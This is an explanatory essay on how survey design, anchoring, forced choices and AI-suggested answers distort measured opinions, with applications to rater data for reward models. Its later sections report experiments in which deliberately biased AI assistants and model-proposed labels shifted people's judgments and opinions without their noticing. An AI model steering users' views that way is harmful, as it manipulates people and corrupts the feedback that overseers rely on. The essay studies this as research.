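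The problem also occurs with real issues, in a milder form. In a Gallup poll from the 1970s that Smith describes, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but 25% did not know whether it was balanced. Not knowing this doesn't prove that someone has no opinion, since a person can reasonably favor balanced budgets without knowing the current figures, but it makes it harder to say what the opinion is about.

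### Answers that are good enough

Online surveys have cast some doubt on the idea that respondents earnestly try to work out what a question means. In *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether their opinion of each of 14 organizations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight were real, such as Greenpeace, and six were invented, including a World Space Agency and a Prague Energy Transition Initiative. A random part of the sample saw a "don't know" button, while the rest could skip a question only by clicking "continue".

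Far fewer people gave opinions about the invented bodies when they had the button. People who answered quickly were also more likely to give one. Andersen and colleagues take this as evidence against imputed meaning and for satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to get through the task. Jon Krosnick applied this idea to surveys in 1991. To answer a question carefully, people have to understand it, search their memory, form a judgment and fit that judgment to the available options. If they are tired, bored or short of time, they may rush through all four steps and stop at the first acceptable answer, which is weak satisficing. In strong satisficing, they skip the search or the judgment. They may then pick at random, agree with whatever the question proposes, or choose an extreme.

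Those habits can also produce lopsided results, so Andersen and colleagues are right that a two-thirds majority for an obscure act doesn't prove that anyone thought about it. But quick answers don't rule out a guess at the meaning. People took about three seconds on average over each invented body, which is probably long enough to like the sound of a World Space Agency because one likes space exploration. Such a guess would be both weak satisficing and imputed meaning. Telling people to take their time and deliberate reduced pseudo-opinions only slightly, as Andersen and colleagues report, whereas the explicit "don't know" option reduced them greatly.

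When Schuman and Presser added a "don't know" option to questions about real issues, the share of people giving that answer typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, 4.7% of people failed to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when interviewers didn't mention the option, and 22.4% when they offered it. Many survey organizations still leave it out because Krosnick and colleagues concluded in 2002 that it encourages people to satisfice, or settle for an easy answer instead of thinking the question through. In their data, from interviews conducted around 1990, offering the option reduced the number of substantive answers without improving the quality of those that remained.

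Another reason for caution, according to Smith, is that many people who decline to take a side have thought about the issue and are torn. In the 1956 interviews, 34% of the answers that took no side were ambivalent ("not sure, it depends") and about 60% were admissions of having no opinion. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers classed 45% of the "don't knows" as ambivalent. People may also say "don't know" to conceal an opinion.

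In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested the two positions with 4,810 Americans and eight current issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax. Half the design relied on a prediction about what happens when a survey doesn't offer "don't know" as an answer. If people with opinions were choosing "don't know" to save effort, removing it should leave the balance of opinion unchanged. If people without opinions were choosing it honestly, removing it should make them guess, which would pull the result toward an even split. If 80 people in a hundred have a view and 60% of them support a policy, adding 20 people who guess at random lowers support from 60% to 58%.

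The option changed the balance of answers on only some of the issues, generally by one to three percentage points. The effects were largest for less informed people and on less prominent issues, where leaving the option out could substantially distort the apparent gap between groups. People who answered despite having the option were also more confident in their answers. Letting people abstain therefore makes little difference to the result on a famous issue. The shifts are small only if the guesses are balanced. If all 20 people without a view had liked the sound of the policy, support in the example would have risen to 68%.

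### Comparisons that force a pick

A rater who compares two chatbot answers is better able to form a view than someone asked about the Public Affairs Act, because she can read both answers. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, some content, such as a routine greeting, gives raters little reason to prefer one answer to another.

When the interface offers only A and B, a rater with no preference has to choose one anyway. Suppose that of 100 raters, 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B, and 40 have no preference. If those 40 choose at random and split evenly, A still wins 65 to 35, but the difference between the Bradley–Terry scores shrinks to 0.62, from 1.10 among the raters with a preference. If the 40 instead save effort by choosing the longer answer, and B is longer, B wins 55 to 45. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score B higher, even though three-quarters of the raters with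 a preference chose A.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of answers from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. They could choose A or B, or abstain by choosing "None", and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The students chose "None" 20% of the time. Two students judged each pair. They gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and picked opposite answers on 19%. On the other 22%, only one of them had a preference.

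These figures give a rough check on whether students chose "None" out of laziness. They imply that both students chose it on about 9% of pairs. So when one student chose "None", the other did too about 45% of the time, more than double the overall rate of 20%. Students who skipped pairs at random would not have matched so often. They may have skipped the same tedious pairs, but it seems more likely that some pairs really are too close to call. A forced choice records those judgments as wins and losses, which hides the difference between a close pair and a controversial one.

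The students also rated each answer separately at a different time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Counting equal ratings as "None", their ratings matched their direct comparisons only 60% of the time, and in 12% of cases the two methods gave opposite winners. Allowing ties therefore doesn't make comparisons interchangeable with ratings, even when the same person judges the same material.

Ties also need a place in the mathematics. A standard extension of Bradley–Terry, due to Davidson, gives them one:

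$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(u_A+u_B)/2}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B} + \nu\, e^{(u_A+u_B)/2}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scores of the two answers, as before, and $\nu$ reflects how readily raters declare a tie. The probability that A wins has the same denominator, with $e^{u_A}$ as its numerator. If $\nu$ is 0.5, two answers with equal scores tie 20% of the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 60% of the time, B wins 22% and they tie 18%. If the difference is 3, ties fall to about 10%. A tie is therefore evidence that the two scores are close, whereas with the original formula we would have to discard it or count it as half a win for each answer.

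Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected 45,900 comparisons from 15 experts in Chinese painting, who could choose either painting or call a tie. They took their main scores from Elo, the system behind chess ratings, and used Davidson's model as a check. The two methods ranked the paintings almost identically once the researchers anchored both to a set of paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. Without those anchors, the two sets of scores differed considerably more. The experts also agreed with one another more in comparisons than in ratings, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage among students. This may be partly because the experts judged specific qualities such as composition and brush technique, while the students judged only "quality".

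Davidson's formula treats every tie as information about the two items. But raters press the same button whether they find two answers equally good or have no idea how to judge them, just as ambivalent and uninformed people both say "don't know" in surveys. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge" would at least let raters show which they mean. Neither study randomly offered the tie option to only some raters, as Elkjær and Wlezien did with "don't know", so neither shows what the raters would have picked if they had been forced to choose.

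### After the interview

Most of these surveys don't follow up after recording an answer. Sturgis and Smith told people who admitted ignorance that the bill was invented, but said nothing to those who had taken a side, for fear of embarrassing them. Some of these people presumably came away believing that they supported a Monetary Control Bill, and nobody contacted them later to find out whether they still did.

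One of Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents chose "don't know" on the estate tax, was asked the same question a few pages later without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". This person was sure that answering had changed nothing. But someone who writes in to complain is unlikely to be typical, and a person who had formed an opinion between the two questions would have had no reason to write.

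Converse's panel covers a much longer period. Among people who switched sides on power and housing between 1956 and 1958, the 1958 answers did not predict the 1960 answers, so the opinions they gave in 1958 apparently did not last. But anyone whose 1956 answer had lasted would have repeated it in 1958 and 1960, and Converse would have counted that person in the hard core. The first interview could have created some of those firm opinions. To find out, he would have needed a similar group of people who were not interviewed in 1956.

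## Experiments in which people see a suggested answer first

People asked about an invented bill have little to go on except its name. In other experiments, people first see a more definite suggestion, such as a number, a label or the rest of a sentence. Psychologists call it anchoring when people's answers move toward something they saw beforehand. Because the researchers assign the suggestions at random, a difference between groups that is too large to be luck must come from the suggestions. The design resembles some current rating work, in which people review labels that a model has already proposed.

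In a classic 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it stopped at, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates, even though the number appeared to be random. In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated anchoring experiments of this kind in 36 samples and found even stronger effects. These experiments asked about facts that people didn't know, but the evidence on whether suggested answers also change what people want is much less settled.

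### Prices that follow a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MIT business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

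The students' rankings were much steadier than their prices. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person has a range of acceptable prices for a product, that almost anything can influence her first choice within that range, and that she then keeps her later prices consistent with it. Someone who has just agreed to pay $25 for an average bottle of wine will offer more than $25 for a rare one. Her prices seem to reflect stable preferences, even though a different first number would have led to different prices.

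The students may have taken the number as a hint about retail prices, so the next experiments used something with no market price. At MIT, 132 people, mostly students, listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. One group then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, a second group answered the same question for 50 cents, and a third group was not asked. Over nine rounds, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group that was not asked.

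People asked for more money for longer sounds, but the gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds. If people discover their real preferences through practice, as Plott argued, the groups should have moved closer together. But nine rounds in less than half an hour may have been too little practice.

People's own first prices also affected their later ones. In another experiment, 90 students priced sounds lasting between 100 seconds and ten minutes. Those who priced the ten-minute sound first asked for $5.16, while those who priced it last, after the shorter ones, asked for $7.15. For the 100-second sound, students asked for $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. Students seem to have picked a middling price for whichever sound came first, and then had to go up or down from there. A rater who scores answers from 1 to 10 could likewise give the first answer of the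 day a middling score and then score later answers relative to it.

At the end of that experiment, the students ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had spoiled. Students with high social security numbers had asked for $5.76 on average to hear the sounds and those with low numbers for $3.55, but the two groups ranked the sound about equally annoying. The number had apparently changed how they converted annoyance into money without changing how annoying they found the sound. This was therefore an instrument effect, even though it lasted the whole session.

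### A formula for the pull

The simplest description of anchoring treats a stated value as a weighted average:

$$\text{stated value} = (1-g) \times \text{own value} + g \times \text{anchor}$$

Here $g$ is the strength of the pull, from 0 for a person who ignores the anchor to 1 for a person who repeats it. If someone's own value for a product is $20, the anchor is $60 and $g$ is 0.3, she will say 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = $32. With an anchor of $10, she would say $17. Each extra dollar on the anchor adds $g$ dollars to the answer, so researchers can estimate $g$ by comparing two groups shown different anchors, without knowing anyone's own value. In the experiment with the scream, raising the anchor by 40 cents raised the average price by about 20 cents, so $g$ was about 0.49.

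The formula summarizes how far answers move but doesn't explain why, and it fails for one group in the same experiment. People given the 50-cent anchor asked for 60 cents on average, while people given no anchor asked for 44. A weighted average of 44 and 50 can't be more than 50. Perhaps many people treated 50 cents as an opening offer and bargained upward.

It is still useful for working out when an anchor would distort a comparison. Suppose a rater would give answer A a 6 and answer B a 4 without an anchor, and $g$ is 0.3. If the screen shows a 9 next to both, she gives them 6.9 and 5.5. A still scores higher, but by 1.4 points instead of 2. If the screen shows a 3 next to A and a 9 next to B, she gives them 5.1 and 5.5, so B scores higher. Showing the same anchor for every item therefore preserves their order, as it did with the keyboard and the trackball, but a suggestion about a particular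 item can reverse it.

Seeing the same suggested score also makes raters look more reliable. Suppose two raters would score an answer 3 and 7 on their own, and a suggested score of 8 moves each of them 30% of the way toward it. They will then say 4.5 and 7.3, which shrinks their disagreement from 4 points to 2.8 and raises their average from 5 to 5.9.

A developer who knew both $g$ and the anchor could reverse the calculation. She would subtract 0.3 × 60 from the stated value of $32, then divide by 0.7 to recover the original $20. But this works only if the person still privately holds the $20 value.

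### Numbers that people know to be random

Later experiments found much weaker effects on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the study of ordinary products with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students generated a random number on a computer instead of using their social security number. When 78 of them said how much they would pay, the correlation between the number and the price was close to zero for all six products. Students with numbers from 80 to 99 offered $28 on average for a cordless keyboard, and students with numbers below 20 offered $31. In a version where 79 students gave selling prices, the number clearly affected the price of only one product, a financial calculator. It had no effect when students priced lotteries.

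The scream experiment was replicated more successfully. Maniadis and colleagues repeated it with 116 people in 2014, and those who saw the high anchor asked for 29% more than those who saw the low one, compared with 50% more in the original experiment.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made it as obvious as possible that the anchor was meaningless. In Amsterdam, 316 students each rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the lowest price they would accept by about two cents, a $g$ of 0.019. This was statistically compatible with no effect, and the upper end of the margin of error was 0.14. With a $g$ of 0.019, the person in the earlier example would say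 $20.76 instead of $32.

Ioannidis and colleagues also reviewed 19 studies of anchoring and prices in which people made decisions for real money. Anchors had a sizable effect when people could have thought the number was informative, and no effect when they could plainly see it was random. The researchers classed social security numbers as doubtful, because about a third of the participants in one earlier experiment said they had thought the number was informative. They concluded that anchoring prices depends on fooling people into seeing a hint where there isn't one. However, only two papers fall in the plainly random category, and one is their own.

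One of Ariely and colleagues' experiments is hard to explain this way. In it, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds and considered an offer for each before pricing it. The offers were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for some students, and the reverse for others. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers. If the students were treating the offers as information, the order shouldn't have mattered, or the latest offer might have counted most. But those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents for the last sound, and those who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents. The first offer still affected their prices more, even though it was for a different sound.

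Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the largest review so far, covers anchoring of every kind, including factual estimates. They pooled 2,601 results and found a large average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. But about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. Effects tended to be smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake. In a new experiment with 1,968 people, reported in an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, financial incentives did not reduce anchoring in the same way.

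These reviews are less reassuring for a developer than they might seem, because anchoring is strongest when the number people see looks informative. If a screen tells a rater that an AI model scored an answer 8 out of 10, that score looks informative and may well be.

Other people's answers can also seem informative. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid to hear the scream. Bids within each group moved closer together from round to round, but the bids of groups that had started with different anchors stayed apart. The students in Amsterdam priced the wine again after trading it, and their new prices moved toward their trading group's average. Some may have been learning what the wine cost in shops. Raters who see each other's scores may likewise come to agree without getting any closer to the scores they would have given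 alone.

### Ratings displayed next to the item

Many websites that recommend films show a predicted rating while asking for the user's own, and the prediction can sway the answer. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked members of the film site MovieLens to rate films they had rated before. For some films, the researchers raised or lowered the prediction that the site displayed. Members' new ratings shifted toward the displayed number whether or not it was accurate. The earlier ratings provided a measure of each member's own opinion, which experiments on prices usually lack.

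Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, had people watch television programs in a laboratory and, in a later experiment, read jokes. Participants saw a rating that supposedly came from a recommender system and gave their own only after watching or reading. They therefore knew what they were judging, but those who had seen a higher rating still gave higher ones. The effect grew linearly with how far the shown rating had been falsified, as the formula predicts for a constant $g$. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which fits the finding that anchors work best when they seem informative.

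Both studies measured ratings, so neither shows whether people enjoyed the program more or just changed their rating. A high prediction might make people watch more attentively or laugh more readily. Or it might only change what they think four stars means, much as social security numbers changed how much people wanted to be paid to hear a scream without changing how annoying it was. Researchers could distinguish these effects by asking people to rank the program against others, or by seeing which programs they chose to watch again.

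A recommender system uses the ratings it collects to make new predictions, so a prediction that is one star too high can raise people's ratings, which then appear to confirm it. A reward model could have the same problem if raters saw its scores while labeling data for its next round of training.

### Labels proposed by a model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this kind of review in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using more than 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. In the main experiment, the workers read excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and picked the themes that applied from a list of 20, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". These labels describe what a speaker was talking about, so they are not preferences. But deciding whether a remark is about "resilience" takes judgment, and people working alone agreed with one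 another only to a low or moderate degree. In that respect, the task resembles deciding whether a chatbot's answer is helpful.

A control group labeled excerpts without suggestions. Three other groups saw themes picked by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. One saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw a form with the suggested options already highlighted. In each group, five people labeled each of the 200 excerpts, and Schroeder and colleagues counted a theme as present if at least three of the five chose it.

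The suggestions did not save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt in the control group and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. They may have spent some of the extra time answering an additional question about whether the suggestions were good. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding.

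The suggestions raised the share of GPT-4's themes that a majority of workers chose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The share that all five workers chose was 8% in the control group and 38% when the form came with the options highlighted. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew an AI had made them.

Majority voting probably made the shift look bigger than it was for individual workers. If each of five people has a 45% chance of choosing a theme, there is a 41% chance that at least three will choose it. If each person's chance rises to 70%, the chance of a majority rises to 84%. Developers often combine several raters' judgments to cancel out individual errors, but when all the raters have seen the same suggestion, majority voting can magnify that suggestion's influence.

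Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels using a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the model picks themes that people don't or misses themes that they do. For example, if a model applies a theme to 20 excerpts, people apply it to 30, and 10 excerpts are in both sets, the F1 score is 2 × 10 / (20 + 30) = 0.4. The same GPT-4 answers scored an average of 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. For "Health Education & Support", the scores were 0.20 and 0.76.

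The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about what New Yorkers had said. In the control group's labels, only 4 of the 200 excerpts mentioned basing decisions on data, making this the rarest personal motive for vaccination. When labelers saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the count was 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

The suggestions didn't necessarily make the labels worse. Someone working through a list of 20 themes can easily overlook one, and she may agree with a suggestion because it is right. Schroeder and colleagues got similar results with suggestions from Llama, an open model made by Meta, and the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the control group. Both models may have missed fewer themes than the workers did, or both may have applied the themes in a way that people don't. Without an independent answer key, the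 study couldn't determine which explanation was right. But the higher score is misleading in either case, because it partly measures how readily people accept the model's suggestions.

Each worker took part in only one condition, so nobody who had seen the suggestions later labeled excerpts without them. Those workers may have come to interpret the conversations in line with GPT-4's labels, or they may have ticked the highlighted boxes without changing their minds.

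*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that recorded people's own answers separately from their revised ones. Participants looked at a group of 12 faces and said whether the faces were more happy or more sad overall. They then saw the answer of an AI system, which the researchers had chosen for its bias, and could change their own. Over 300 rounds, they switched 32.7% of the time when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The paper also reports that working with the biased system made people's own judgments more biased, not just their revised answers.

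An effect of that size could erase a fairly clear preference. In the earlier example, 73% of raters preferred the gentle answer A. If every rater saw a verdict in favor of B, and 32.7% of those who preferred A switched, A's share would fall to 49%. The reward model would learn to score the two answers about equally. But judging faces is a perceptual task, and people may be harder to sway from a preference about tone, or easier to sway if that preference was weak to begin with.

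### Suggested sentences and later opinions

Autocomplete offers to finish a sentence as someone types, and the person can accept the suggestion as her own words. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

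*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on public questions such as the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should vote. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the AI assistant offered to complete the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

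After writing, people rated their position on the issue from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes". Those who had written with the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than those who had not. If someone would otherwise have chosen 3 and the assistant argued for 5, a shift of half a point corresponds to a $g$ of 0.25. Most participants did not realize that the suggestions were biased or that the assistant had influenced them. About three-quarters of those who used it described its suggestions as reasonable and balanced.

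Williams-Ceci and colleagues could show more than Schroeder and colleagues because they asked for people's opinions in a separate survey after the writing was over. Schroeder and colleagues' workers answered with the suggestion still in view. A participant who had accepted a sentence just to finish the essay sooner could disagree with it in the survey. Opinions shifted as well, which suggests that many people had changed their minds, at least for the moment.

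One explanation for the effect is that the suggestions brought the arguments they contained to mind. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this. If it is right, the effect should fade as people remember other considerations. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the explanation by showing some people similar suggestions as ordinary text. Reading the text had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant, so having the arguments in mind can't fully explain the effect.

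An earlier version of the paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, attributed part of the difference to people working the biased views into their essays. This would fit Feldman and Lynch's idea that people use an answer they have just given as the basis for the next one. The published abstract states more cautiously that easier recall does not fully explain the effect. That caution seems right, because Science News reports that even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward the assistant's side. Perhaps they repeated its points in their own words, or had to think about each suggestion in order to reject it. Those who accepted nothing were not a random group, so their results are harder to interpret than the overall comparison.

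Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterward, but both groups' opinions moved just as people's did without a warning. To correct for the bias, a person has to know which way her opinion moved and by how much, and she has no record of the opinion she would have formed alone. Learning of the bias may therefore not return her to what she thought before, even though one might expect it to if the suggestions had affected only her answers. So telling raters that a model's suggestions may be wrong is a poor substitute for not showing the suggestions.

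A survey on the same day can't show how long such a change lasts. Someone who has just written an essay against the death penalty may also give a matching answer to seem consistent. In a stronger test, researchers would ask both groups related questions some weeks later, in a different form and without the assistant. Such a test would have given mixed results for Ariely and colleagues' anchors, which affected prices over nine rounds and carried over to new sounds but did not affect how people ranked annoyances. If people who wrote with a biased assistant also ranked the issue differently against other issues, or gave money to a different campaign, it would be hard to argue that only their answers had changed.

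Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he uses AI for help with writing only after putting down his own thoughts. Developers could likewise have raters record a choice before any suggestion appears, as the experiment with faces did. The suggestion on an item then couldn't influence that choice, though suggestions on earlier items still could. To measure that influence, developers would also need some raters who never see suggestions.

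## Experiments on whether choosing and explaining change what people like

Choosing might change what a rater likes even when she sees no suggested answer. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1950s with the free-choice design, in which people rate a set of things, choose between two of them, and then rate the whole set again. *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) introduced the design. Brehm's participants rated household products and got to keep the one they chose. In the second round, they tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower.

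Researchers add the rise in the chosen item's rating to the fall in the rejected item's rating and call the total the spread. If someone raises her rating of the lamp she chose from 5 to 6 and lowers her rating of the toaster she rejected from 5 to 4.5, the spread is 1.5.

Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to Festinger, the faults of the chosen option and the merits of the rejected one clash with the decision and make people uncomfortable, so they adjust their liking to fit it. Daryl Bem later proposed self-perception theory, in which people work out what they like partly by noticing what they choose, without any discomfort. Both theories predict that a rater who likes two answers about equally and picks the gentle one will then like it a little more.

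Over the next fifty years, researchers found a spread after choices between art prints, jobs or smells, and in amnesia patients, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Most of these experiments had the same flaw.

### A spread without any change in preference

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the free-choice design can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a rater's true liking stays at 5.5 for answer A and 4.5 for answer B, but her ratings vary randomly around those values.

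1. She rates both answers, and this time the noise happens to give each of them a 5. The researcher sees a tie and picks the pair for that reason.
2. She chooses between them. Her choices usually follow her true liking, so she picks A 85% of the time and B 15% of the time.
3. She rates both again with fresh noise. On average A gets 5.5 and B gets 4.5, whichever she chose.
4. The researcher subtracts the rejected answer's new rating from the chosen answer's. The result averages +1 when she chose A and −1 when she chose B.

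The average spread is therefore

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-1) = 0.7$$

The chosen answer appears to have gained 0.7 points on the rejected one, although her preferences have not changed. She already liked one answer more than the other. The first ratings did not show this difference, but her choice revealed which one she preferred. Collecting more data would make the estimate of 0.7 more precise but would not remove this error.

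Chen and Risen found a similar error in an earlier experiment with children and monkeys. Egan, Santos and Bloom had picked three stickers that a child seemed to like equally and let the child choose between two of them, A and B. The child then chose between the rejected sticker, B, and the third, C. Children picked B only 37% of the time, and the researchers took this as a sign that rejecting B had made them like it less. But a child who prefers A to B could rank the stickers A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B, and two of these three rankings put C above B. If all three are equally likely, children with fixed preferences should pick B about 33% of the time.

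To measure the artifact, Chen and Risen asked 80 students at the University of Chicago to rank 15 art prints twice. Each student chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design, and half chose after it, when their choice could no longer influence it. The spread was 2.20 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it, a difference well within the range of chance.

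The students in that experiment made a dozen choices and knew they would take home only one poster, so perhaps no single choice mattered enough to cause dissonance. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second experiment with 100 students, who were sure to receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who hadn't. The difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.06). Even if choosing did have an effect, almost half of the spread in Brehm's design was an artifact.

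Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants with fixed preferences and found that hard choices produced a larger spread than easy ones. Researchers had long treated this pattern as evidence of dissonance, since a hard choice should cause more discomfort, but it could also arise because researchers learn more about someone's existing preferences from a hard choice. If she rates one print 9 and another 2, her choice is easy to predict and adds little information to the ratings.

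Anyone who groups answers by whether a rater chose them and then looks at her later scores can make the same mistake. If the chosen answers get higher scores the second time, the rater may have become attached to them, or her first scores may have been inaccurate.

### When the artifact runs the other way

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that people with fixed preferences must show a positive spread. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed that the proof is wrong. It assumes that if someone's first ratings of two items differ by a certain amount, her second ratings will differ by the same amount on average. But a large gap in the first ratings is often partly due to chance, so the gap in the second ratings tends to be smaller.

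In the worked case, suppose the first ratings had been 6 for A and 4 for B instead of 5 for both. The gap would then shrink from 2 to its true size of 1. If the rater chose A, the chosen answer's lead would fall by 1. If she chose B, the chosen answer would go from 2 points behind to 1 point behind, a gain of 1. The average spread would be 0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × 1 = −0.7, so choosing would seem to have made her favor her chosen answers less.

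Both results come from one formula:

$$\text{average spread} = (g - D)(2p - 1)$$

Here $g$ is the true gap between the better item and the worse one, $D$ is the gap in the first ratings, and $p$ is the probability of choosing the better item. The artifact is positive when the first ratings understate the true gap and negative when they overstate it. It is zero when $p$ is 0.5, because the choice is then unrelated to what the person likes.

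Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that Chen and Risen's conclusion holds when the first ratings are equal, as in the original worked example. The proof requires only that ratings and choices follow true liking with independent errors, and that people sometimes give equal ratings to items they don't like equally. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 19, the artifact was positive for tied items and negative for items rated two or more points apart.

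Alós-Ferrer and Shi concluded that the old experiments are still informative. If those experiments had measured only noise, some should have found a negative spread, but nearly all found a positive one. This argument is weaker than it looks because researchers testing dissonance usually picked closely matched items, as Alós-Ferrer and Shi acknowledge, and the artifact is positive for those. Journals may also have been less willing to publish negative results. Experiments with better designs are more convincing than a reinterpretation of the old ones.

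### Experiments that remove the artifact

One solution is to make people believe they have chosen something when they haven't. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway. The screen actually showed only strings of nonsense, for two milliseconds. The computer then displayed two destinations and marked one as the person's choice. People later gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they thought they had chosen. Their ratings did not rise when they knew that a computer had made the choice.

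*I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports an experiment in which participants made blind choices between faces and then learned that those choices had been random. When they rated the faces again, they still liked the "chosen" ones more than before. They had no reason to justify their choices or to infer anything from them, so neither dissonance nor self-perception explains the result well. The experiment had only 22 participants and needs repeating. Critics also object that picking something unseen is hardly a choice, and that real decisions may have different effects.

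Alós-Ferrer and others let people make real choices but arranged the pairs so that the outcome was predictable. They took two items that a person had rated equally and paired one with something she liked better, so that it usually lost, and the other with something she liked less, so that it usually won. Izuma and Murayama noted that this design doesn't fully remove the artifact if researchers discard the pairs in which people chose unexpectedly, but the effect remained when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues kept every pair.

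*On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) proposes designs that use the symmetry of the experiment instead of a control group. If preferences are fixed and the noise is the same each time, the first and second ratings are interchangeable, so a person's choice should conflict with each equally often. Data from a snack experiment in Lee and Holyoak's *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (2023) allow a rough check. People's choices agreed with only their later ratings about 9% of the time and with only their earlier ratings about 6%. The difference suggests that something changed, though people may also have become better at using the rating scale.

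Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that accounted for the artifact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of conventional studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs meant to exclude the artifact. It found an average effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication explained the effect.

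Chen and Risen's second experiment shows roughly how large 0.40 is, since its result works out at about 0.38. Choosing between two prints moved them one extra place apart in a ranking of 15. This is a real but small change in preference, and it occurred between prints that people had liked about equally. A change of this size would seldom reverse a clear preference, though it could easily change which of two similarly liked items a person prefers.

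Lee and Holyoak mainly wanted to know when the change happens. They had 178 people rate pictures of 100 snacks on a scale from 1 to 100, consider 50 pairs, and rate every snack again. Some participants rated both snacks in each pair just before clicking on the one they preferred. In those ratings, the snack they went on to choose had already gained 4.0 points on the other since the first ratings. By the final ratings, the gain had fallen to about 2 points. Another group rated both snacks in each pair without clicking, and the snack they rated higher counted as their choice. Their gain was 6.5 points during the comparison and 2.2 at the end. This group may have exaggerated the difference to make their choice clear, but that can't explain the shift in the group that clicked.

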